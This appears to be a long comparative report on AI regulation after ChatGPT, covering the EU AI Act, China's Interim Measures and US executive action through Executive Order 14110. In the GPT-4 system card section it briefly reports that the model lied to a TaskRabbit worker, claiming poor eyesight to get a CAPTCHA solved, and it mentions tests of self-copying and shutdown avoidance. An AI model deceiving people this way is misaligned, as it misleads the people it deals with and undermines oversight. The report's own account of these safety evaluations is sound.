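People who worked on the Act disagree about whether the general-purpose chapter was a panic measure. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, discussed its history in a September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, as reported in *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post hostile to the Act. He said that ChatGPT, which appeared a week before the Council finalised its position, caused "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". He pointed to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and to a 2023 speech in which the Commission's president raised the possibility of human extinction. In his account, politicians whose terms ended in 2024 wanted a law quickly. They added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text and left its risk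 categories unchanged. Mazzini now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all, and would have preferred to close specific gaps.

In July 2026 Uuk replied, in effect, that the gap was known from the 2021 consultation and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". Lawmakers then revised the text during the negotiations, as one would hope. Neither man is neutral. Mazzini is defending his original design, while Uuk helped shape the provisions and works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Mazzini blames for the alarm.

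The Slovenian and French drafts support Uuk's account of the gap, since both covered general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release. The text that Mazzini calls nearly finished therefore already had provisions on these systems. Parliament's work was also well advanced by spring 2023. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft of 14 April, would have required companies supplying foundation models for high-risk products to agree in writing on the information and technical access they would provide.

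A tier for the most capable models first appeared in October 2023. Uuk describes Parliament's text of June 2023 as a "tiered regime", but its only tier was a set of extra duties for generative models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the weeks after the deal, notes that the compute threshold also entered the debate late, and that negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

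The draft's wording also shows the rush. Between 28 November and 6 December, the drafters deleted the reach criterion but kept a clause allowing the AI Office to designate models with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", even though that clause had itself become point b). The open-source exemption referred to a paragraph 1(e) that no longer existed. Such errors are common in working drafts, and the published law has the references right, but this was the draft under discussion on the day the final negotiations began.

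The same document gives some support to Mazzini's complaint about alarm. It lists, among possible systemic risks, help with making chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". Parliament's Article 28b had covered health, safety, the environment and democracy in general terms. Whether the new list reflects panic or better information depends on how likely one thinks those events are. The drafters attributed the list to "international approaches". The G7 had published its code and Britain had hosted its AI safety summit only weeks earlier.

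ChatGPT, then, changed the remedy and the number of politicians willing to vote for one. I think the hurry was mostly due to the elections and the four weeks lost after 10 November. Mazzini's criticism that lawmakers left the old categories alone is fair, since the high-risk list still depends on intended use and the rules for models are separate from it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* defends this arrangement, arguing that the Act still matches duties to risks and that the two tiers follow the Digital Services Act, an EU law that puts general duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on the largest.

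### The code of practice and the delay

The Act left much of the detail for later. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission accepted it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

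The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

The rules for high-risk systems, the older part of the law, have fared worse. Companies selling these systems were supposed to rely on technical standards that would turn legal phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something they could test. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August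 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on the code instead.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council's statement on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.

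The rules the Commission proposed in 2021 for systems with a known purpose proved hardest to put into practice, although the three governments had warned in 2023 against untested rules for models. As a result, the developer of a chatbot has had legal duties since August 2025, while a company that sells the same technology as a hiring tool will not have to meet the high-risk requirements until the end of 2027.

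## China's Interim Measures for generative AI

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public in China have had legal duties since 15 August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that polices online content, drafted these duties within months of ChatGPT's release. It could reuse much of the rules on synthetic media it had just finished, but it also kept an older view of AI that fitted language models badly.

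### The deep synthesis rules

Chinese officials became concerned about deepfakes between 2017 and 2019. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the internet company Tencent persuaded policymakers to replace the word "deepfakes" with the more innocuous "deep synthesis". The CAC published draft rules under that name in January 2022.

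According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), officials approved the final text at a meeting on 3 November 2022. The CAC and two ministries signed it on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it on 11 December.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, AGORA's English translation) defined deep synthesis broadly, from face swapping and music to "question-and-answer dialogues", so the rules covered services like ChatGPT. But most of the specific duties assumed a tool for making or altering one piece of media that might then fool other people. Companies whose tools edited faces or voices had to assess their security and remind users to get the consent of the person shown. The rules also defined training data as "annotated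 or benchmark datasets", whereas a language model learns mostly from unannotated text.

The CAC could reuse its algorithm registry, security assessments and labelling rules for chatbots. It had created the registry for recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a news or video feed. The developer of an algorithm that can influence public opinion must describe the training method and data, and the CAC publishes part of the filing. A company must also carry out a security assessment before launching a service that can influence public opinion. The labelling rules required companies to put an unobtrusive mark in whatever their services generated, and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public.

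The registry also gave officials some practice. At early meetings about the filings, CAC staff reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the agency had gained through the registry some contacts in the industry and an imperfect source of feedback.

The CAC nevertheless judged the new rules insufficient, and Sheehan gives several reasons. Labels are less useful on text than on a faked video, since someone talking to a chatbot usually knows that a machine is answering. The rules were not written for a product with so many uses. They also covered only services provided over the internet, not software that runs offline.

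ChatGPT also contradicted a belief about China's standing in AI. Sheehan and Scott Singer write in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that many in the Communist Party had thought China was level with the United States in key areas of AI, or even ahead. They based this partly on the success of Chinese facial recognition companies, which was real but was little evidence of China's strength in language models.

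### The draft's accuracy duty

The CAC published a 21-article draft of the new rules on 11 April 2023 and accepted public comments until 10 May. DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), shows that the draft drew heavily on existing rules. Every public service would need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and images and video would need labels under the 2022 rules. The main additions concerned text and training data. Generated content would have to be "true and accurate", and providers would have to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have three months to prevent a recurrence through retraining or similar methods.

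A language model can't meet these requirements because developers train it to predict text, whether or not the text is true. For each position in a text, the model gives every possible next word fragment a probability. Training then applies a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. If 80% of the training texts that name Australia's capital give it as Canberra and 20% as Sydney, the average penalty is smallest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. A chatbot that picks its words at random according to these probabilities will then answer Sydney one time in five.

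Cleaning the data would help with Sydney, but a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. From accurate biographies, it learns that "was born in" comes before the name of a place, so when asked about someone it has barely read about, it may name a plausible town. Such inventions are called hallucinations. Developers can make them rarer with further training or by letting the model look things up, but small error rates add up over a long answer. If each statement has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-statement answer is entirely right only about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

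The deadline for corrections had a similar flaw. The CAC had years of experience making social media companies delete false posts, but a model does not store a false claim as a separate entry that can be deleted. The parameters that produce the claim also produce many other answers, so retraining may suppress it for one wording of a question but not another.

The drafters included a procedure for bad output, so they did not expect models to be perfect. They seem to have believed that a diligent company could find errors and remove them for good. Or they may never have meant the clause literally, since a standard nobody can meet lets officials decide whom to punish. China's rules on recommendation algorithms also tell companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a phrase too vague to enforce. Either way, a company wanting to launch a chatbot in April 2023 could not know whether it would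 be breaking the law.

### Draft and final text compared

The final text, now called the Interim Measures, came out on 13 July 2023, according to the US Air Force's Air University. AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), can be compared with the draft clause by clause.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
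|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China; explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of training data | Provider must ensure it (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to increase it (Art. 7) |
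| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Real-name checks | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause; provider signs a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| User profiling | Banned, if based on what users type or how they use the service (Art. 11) | No ban; provider must not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
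| Correcting a model | Prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Support for industry | One article, on innovation, international cooperation and secure software (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security; support for shared computing resources, public training data and Chinese-made chips (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

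Some of these changes were smaller than they look. The draft's scope clause is ambiguous in Chinese and can be read as covering only companies that develop or use AI to serve the public. The final text adopted this narrower reading, which favoured the industry. Users did not gain anonymity either, because the deep synthesis rules, which cover chatbots, still required providers to verify users' identities.

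The final accuracy clauses require companies to "increase" accuracy, where the draft required them to "ensure" it. This replaced a guarantee with a duty to make an effort, which companies can show they have made. The drafters also dropped the fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan that the draft would have added where no other law set a penalty. They limited the security assessment and filing requirements to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

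The final Measures kept almost all of the draft's political requirements. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, and bear responsibility as the producers of whatever their models generate. Zou, a law scholar, and Zhang, a journalism scholar, describe the Measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of content. The final text was stricter than the draft in one respect, because it added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. The draft would have left that information with the companies unless a user complained.

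### Who asked for changes

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published new wording for particular articles. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who took part in the debate, wrote an analysis of the result titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase borrowed from party language. Baidu, the search engine company, had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, and it quietly lobbied for similar changes. Law firms also commented, including Han Kun (2023), which described the draft's practical difficulties and suggested ways around them.

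The evidence that other ministries asked for changes is less direct. Six other agencies signed the final version in July 2023, but this proves little, because the CAC had also published its drafts of the recommendation and deep synthesis rules alone and brought in co-signing ministries for the final versions. Which agencies signed matters more. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had signed neither of the earlier rules. This time it signed directly after the CAC and ahead of the five others, an order that reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The science and education ministries were also new signatories.

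Sheehan explains such changes with a model that he calls the policy funnel. It has four layers:

- Real-world roots are the events and conditions that create a need for policy and limit the options, such as ChatGPT's release or the state of the economy.
- Xi Jinping's views and party ideology determine what counts as a problem. Xi asked in 2018 for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but apparently left the detail to others.
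- The "world of ideas" is where academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions.
- The party and state bureaucracies compete to turn the results into rules.

A proposal may move back and forth between the layers several times. Sheehan published the model on 10 July 2023, three days before the final Measures appeared, while debate over the draft continued. The outcome fits the model well. ChatGPT prompted the Measures, the party's demand for content control was never up for discussion, and scholars and companies could argue freely about nearly everything else.

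The funnel explains how critics could change the draft, but not why they made it more lenient, since public debate has also made Chinese AI rules stricter. Sheehan (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that a 2020 magazine article described how delivery apps endangered couriers through the routes and times they set. After a public outcry, the CAC added protections for such workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms.

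### Slow growth and American competition

The paper for the Carnegie Endowment offers another explanation, that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, the government fined technology companies and wrote strict rules for algorithms. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1%, and protests broke out against the Covid lockdowns. That October, the United States restricted China's supply of advanced chips. These restrictions had only a modest effect at first, but nobody could know that in late 2022. After these setbacks, and with ChatGPT showing an American lead, the leadership was ready to give up some control in exchange for growth.

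Economic pressure and the chip controls can't by themselves explain what changed between April and July 2023, because growth had already slumped and the controls were six months old when the CAC wrote its very strict April draft. These pressures probably began to influence the rules once the scholars, Baidu and the NDRC had entered the discussion, because the CAC's job is to control content and the NDRC's is to produce growth. The two explanations are compatible. Sheehan helped to write both, and the funnel's first layer includes China's growth prospects and its global standing in AI. On this reading, the economy pushed the rules towards leniency, and the consultation determined which clauses were loosened.

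Sheehan and Singer also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous. A social media post can reach millions of people, while a chatbot gives each user a separate answer, so an occasional forbidden sentence about Taiwan does less political harm. No public record shows whether officials corrected a belief about the technology in this way or made a concession to growth without changing their beliefs.

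### From guarantees to pass rates

The Measures required companies to assess their services but did not define a passing result. TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, supplied the details in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*. Under the February 2024 version, companies check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They also test the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The checks mostly concern forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. Inaccuracy counts mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

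This standard corrected the mistake in the April draft by accepting that a model will produce some bad answers and limiting how many. It is still burdensome, but companies now have a clearer way to comply. The CAC has also sent teams to test how models handle politically sensitive questions.

Approvals have sped up since. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November 2026, gives a total of 1,245 by the end of October. The CAC has therefore registered about 43 new services a month since the start of 2025, compared with about 20 a month in 2024. Another 955 apps that run on already approved models had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. Each app has to display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The September and October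 registrations included three services that run on the phone itself, a kind of software that the deep synthesis rules had left out.

The totals show that the system can process many applicants, but not how many it rejected or how models behave after approval.

In March 2025 China adopted separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Providers must add visible notices and hidden labels in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The Carnegie Endowment paper counts these rules among the signs that China was tightening control again after DeepSeek-R1's success had restored the leadership's confidence. They are weak evidence for that, since the deep synthesis rules had required visible labels and hidden marks since January 2023. The other signs are mixed. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, but the CAC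 was approving chatbots faster than ever. China's economy was still weak, and the paper leaves open which way policy will go.

The Measures are also becoming outdated because they cover only services offered to the public, with the strictest rules for those that can influence public opinion. A company that builds a very capable model and uses it only internally has no duties under them. This approach made sense when officials mainly feared forbidden content. Since then, senior Chinese scientists have warned that people could lose control of AI. The party's leadership called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

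### The postponed AI law

A general AI law could close that gap. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would prepare a draft for the legislature, and Sheehan expected the law to build on the existing rules. The government then delayed the law as priorities shifted towards development, and kept adding to its narrower rules.

China is again planning a comprehensive AI law but has set no date for it. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, describes the government's legislative plans of 11 May 2026. The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Under the legislature's more cautious plan, the responsible bodies were to research and draft a text, and lawmakers would consider it as circumstances allowed. One of the scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences,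 said the right moment to legislate depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the existing rules. Zhi also recommended moving the rules on registration and security assessments into higher-ranking law when the time is right, and noted that China had already added clauses on AI to its Cybersecurity Law.

On 3 November 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng again promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. China still had no national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement the next day.

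## US executive action in 2023, from voluntary guidance to Executive Order 14110

The United States had no general AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Congress was not close to passing one. American policy in 2023 therefore came mainly from the White House, which relied on voluntary guidance, company promises, and powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Late in the year, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to federal agencies. The order imposed few duties on companies, but section 4.2 required developers of the largest models to report on them to the government.

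### Guidance from before ChatGPT

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, after a year of consultation. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, that they should not discriminate, and that people should have a say in how these systems use their data, know when a system is making decisions about them, and be able to reach a human who can correct mistakes. The principles were not binding, and a disclaimer near the front states that the Blueprint "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

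It responded to well-documented harms from unsafe or biased hospital software, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old discrimination, and companies that tracked people without their knowledge. The science office defined the scope by a system's effects on people, because definitions of the technology "change with the speed of innovation". The principles applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. This was a sensible way to keep them from going out of date, since they would cover a language model once a landlord used one to choose tenants.

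The detailed expectations were written for systems with a single purpose. The appendix lists dozens of examples, from predictive policing and credit scoring to ankle monitors, and none is a general-purpose model. In sensitive fields such as employment, systems were to be "narrowly scoped to address a defined goal", and companies were to test them for each specific use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot limit it to one goal or test it for each use. Chatbots appear as an example of good practice, because customer service software can pass difficult cases to human staff.

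Who the science office consulted may explain some of this. The office held six public panels, on subjects such as criminal justice and health care, and collected 130 written responses on biometric technologies such as facial recognition. It also met with Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind, but OpenAI is not on its published list of participants.

The second piece of guidance came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law, and work began in 2021, well before generative AI made headlines (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). NIST published the final version, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The framework is voluntary and applies to any use of AI. A company that follows it maps a system's risks in the setting where it is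 used, measures them, decides how to manage them, and assigns clear internal responsibility for each step. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

NIST's staff understood general-purpose models better than the science office did. In an appendix, they warned that large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are hard to predict. NIST also recognised that a company using someone else's model may not realise that its use creates risks the developer did not foresee. It admitted that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", but offered little guidance specific to those risks. It expected to formally review the framework by 2028.

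In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to root out bias in the AI they used. The White House still saw AI mainly as a source of unfair decisions about people, and the order reflected that. This view was correct and remains so, but it left out the harm a user might do with a very capable model.

### GPT-4's system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, had tried to get harmful results from the model. They found that it could make information about weapons easier to find than a search engine did, but that this alone would not enable someone to build one. It could explain some software vulnerabilities and draft fraudulent emails, but it was no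 better than existing tools at breaking into computers.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found that they could not. In one trial, however, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight.

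GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, two months before the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. No law required OpenAI to tell the government that the model existed. The company also withheld the model's size and the computing power and data used to train it, citing competition and safety. Officials received useful information about the model's dangers, but OpenAI decided when they got it and what it covered.

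### What participants remembered

People who described the White House's change of mind in 2023 hardly mentioned GPT-4. Diamond's June 2023 CNN report, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, credits the surge of interest in ChatGPT with making AI a central priority and does not mention GPT-4. Several people who had advised the White House told CNN they had worried that it was giving AI too little attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee spoke of a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, said that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear". Specialists had long known about the concerns, and now the public shared them.

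This evidence suggests that ChatGPT changed how much AI mattered to officials more than it changed what they thought AI could do. Another explanation for the new urgency is a change of staff. Jeff Zients, who knew the technology industry well, became Biden's chief of staff in February, and one official called him an "accelerator" of the work. Zients told CNN that officials had to "measure time in weeks". He and Biden both feared that the government would try to control AI too late, as it had with social media.

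An aide demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office by asking it to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and turn the summary into a Bruce Springsteen song. The chatbot also explained the lawsuit as if to a first grader and drafted a formal legal brief, according to Quartz's interview with Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar.

Diamond, Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, date this demonstration to April, and Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, to March. It must have followed GPT-4's release, because Biden chose the case after giving Springsteen a medal on 21 March. Neither account identifies the model that wrote the answers. Free ChatGPT accounts used an older model, but paying subscribers could choose GPT-4.

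Biden did not immediately adopt a new policy after the demonstration. On 4 April he met his council of science advisers to discuss AI. He highlighted the Blueprint in his public remarks, according to Ambrose (2023) in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*.

His aides also showed him deepfake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had encountered software that clones a voice from a three-second sample. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, trace the order's plans for labelling and watermarking AI content to these worries. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could produce pictures or voices that spring, so other products had more influence on this part of the order.

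All these accounts come from people with a reason to present the president as quick and attentive. Reed even mentioned a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI that Biden had watched at Camp David. The accounts are still reasonable evidence of what officials discussed, but weaker evidence of where the order's more technical provisions came from.

### From the May meeting to the July commitments

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House (American Presidency Project, 2023). Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Bose and Shepardson, in the Reuters report *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, again cited the popularity of apps like ChatGPT as background to the meeting.

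Biden also wanted to hear from people outside the industry. On 20 June he met academics and other experts in San Francisco and told them "I have a lot to learn", according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. By then White House officials were negotiating a set of promises with the companies.

Seven companies announced the result on 21 July. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more joined in September. They promised to:

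- have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behaviour before release;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made a picture or recording;
- publish what their models could do, where they failed and which uses were inappropriate;
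- give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

No law enforced these promises. Those that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 among the existing models. GPT-4 was therefore exempt from those promises, but it became a benchmark for later models.

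GPT-4's influence is easier to find in the documents than in people's recollections. The dangers that OpenAI's testers examined in March reappeared in the July commitments, and then in the list of test results that the October order required companies to report.

| Danger | GPT-4 system card, March | Company commitments, July | Executive order, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical | Biological, chemical and radiological | Biological, by non-state actors |
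| Computer attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; fraud by email | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them |
| Use of tools | A model connected to chemistry software and web searches | Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Copying itself | Test by the Alignment Research Center | Ability of models to copy themselves | Possibility of self-replication or propagation |

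The Blueprint's examples cover none of the four dangers. This does not prove that officials copied the list from the system card, because OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the commitments, and AI researchers had discussed all these dangers before GPT-4. But the card did show that a developer could test for them and report the results, which made it reasonable for a government to ask for such reports.

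Before ChatGPT, the White House also had its own specialists in AI and national security, including Ben Buchanan, who later became Biden's special adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior White House official in 2021 and 2022, hired Buchanan from the Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Almost all of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

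Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to promote an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government. Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. The newspaper concedes that the funding does not show that donors dictated anyone's views. Its evidence concerns chip controls more than the executive order.

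The companies negotiated the July commitments openly, so their influence does not have to be inferred. A firm that had already tested its best model for these dangers gave up little by promising to test the next one too.

### Writing the order

In June the White House had already promised executive action, so the commitments were a stopgap. Reed led the drafting of the order. Former president Barack Obama, whose administration had published a report on AI in 2016, met company heads and members of Congress and advised Biden's staff. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with present harms such as biased algorithms. Biden's final review of the text with his aides on 26 October was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

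The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cites the Blueprint and the NIST framework as its foundations and directs agencies to work on hiring, housing, health care, immigration and competition. Unlike the EU Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, it mostly leaves each agency to apply its existing powers to its own sector. Section 4, the longest, covers safety and security. It gives NIST 270 days to write a companion to its January framework for generative AI, which implies that the framework alone was not enough.

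### What companies had to report

The reporting rules in Section 4.2 centered on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and worked in many settings. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Examples of these tasks were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards in the finished product, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt a developer from reporting.

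The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require regular reports from any company developing such a model, or showing an intention to develop one. The company had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them;
- the results of adversarial tests, which the order calls red-teaming, and what it had done in response.

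Anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips had to report its location and total computing power, even if they weren't training a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting rules for models covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold that EU negotiators chose that December. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

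A separate provision required the department to propose regulations under which American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would report foreigners training large models on their machines. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the provision relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

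Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 was mainly meant to give officials information they had lacked. With GPT-4, they had depended on a document that OpenAI chose to publish on release day, seven months after training ended. Under section 4.2, they would learn of a comparable project, and of how much computing power the company had, while the company was still planning it. The section did not let the government stop a project, because companies needed no licence to train or release a model and no test had a pass mark.

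Executive Order 14110 required companies only to report test results, although *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) describes the testing itself as mandatory. Until NIST had written guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had "conducted", so a developer that ran no tests had no results to report. The order legally obliged companies to provide the information but gave officials no means of checking it against the model.

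Some commentators thought that no model on the market in late 2023 was large enough to fall under section 4.2, which was consistent with its purpose of learning about the next generation. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) quoted the opinion that this was "the first time where the government is ahead of things", which was fair praise for section 4.2.

In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline and that the biggest developers now had to report. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. BIS had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

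### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. The Act's best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of a manufacturer's other orders and pay for new production. Biden invoked it to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and critical infrastructure.

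Opponents in Congress and industry soon campaigned against the order, or at least against the parts that affected companies. They argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to get things made, but the country had no shortage of language models and the order did not ask anyone to build one. They also argued that if a president could demand safety reports from any industry whose products might matter to national defence, the Act would let presidents regulate almost anything without Congress.

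Defenders replied that the Act covers much more than production. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power the Commerce Department had long used to survey companies that matter to defence. Raul and Mushka add that another provision allows the president to ensure reliable sources of critical technologies. Congress has amended the Act many times, and in 1988 used it to authorise government reviews of foreign investment. Trump and Biden both relied on the Act during the Covid pandemic. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security.

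The defence is convincing for a survey of who is training large models and where, but less so for a permanent duty to report how a commercial product performed in safety tests, which looks more like regulating a consumer industry. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

The choice of law also limited what the order could do. Officials could use an information-gathering power to learn that a model was dangerous, but they would have needed another law to keep it off the market.

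### Revocation and what remained

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. The election explains the revocation, which was unrelated to DeepSeek's release of R1 the same day.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the old order, remove whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an AI action plan within 180 days. It rested on the belief that free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs had made the United States the world leader in AI, and that government requirements threatened that lead. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", reflecting a suspicion that developers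 and Biden's officials had built their politics into the models. It created no substitute for the reports required under section 4.2 of the old order.

The reporting duty in Biden's order reached only a handful of very large developers, so it is hard to argue from what companies had to do that the order burdened the industry. Critics had a better case that it might lead to more regulation. The order told officials to take steps towards making NIST's voluntary guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, and it encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to use its rule-making powers on AI.

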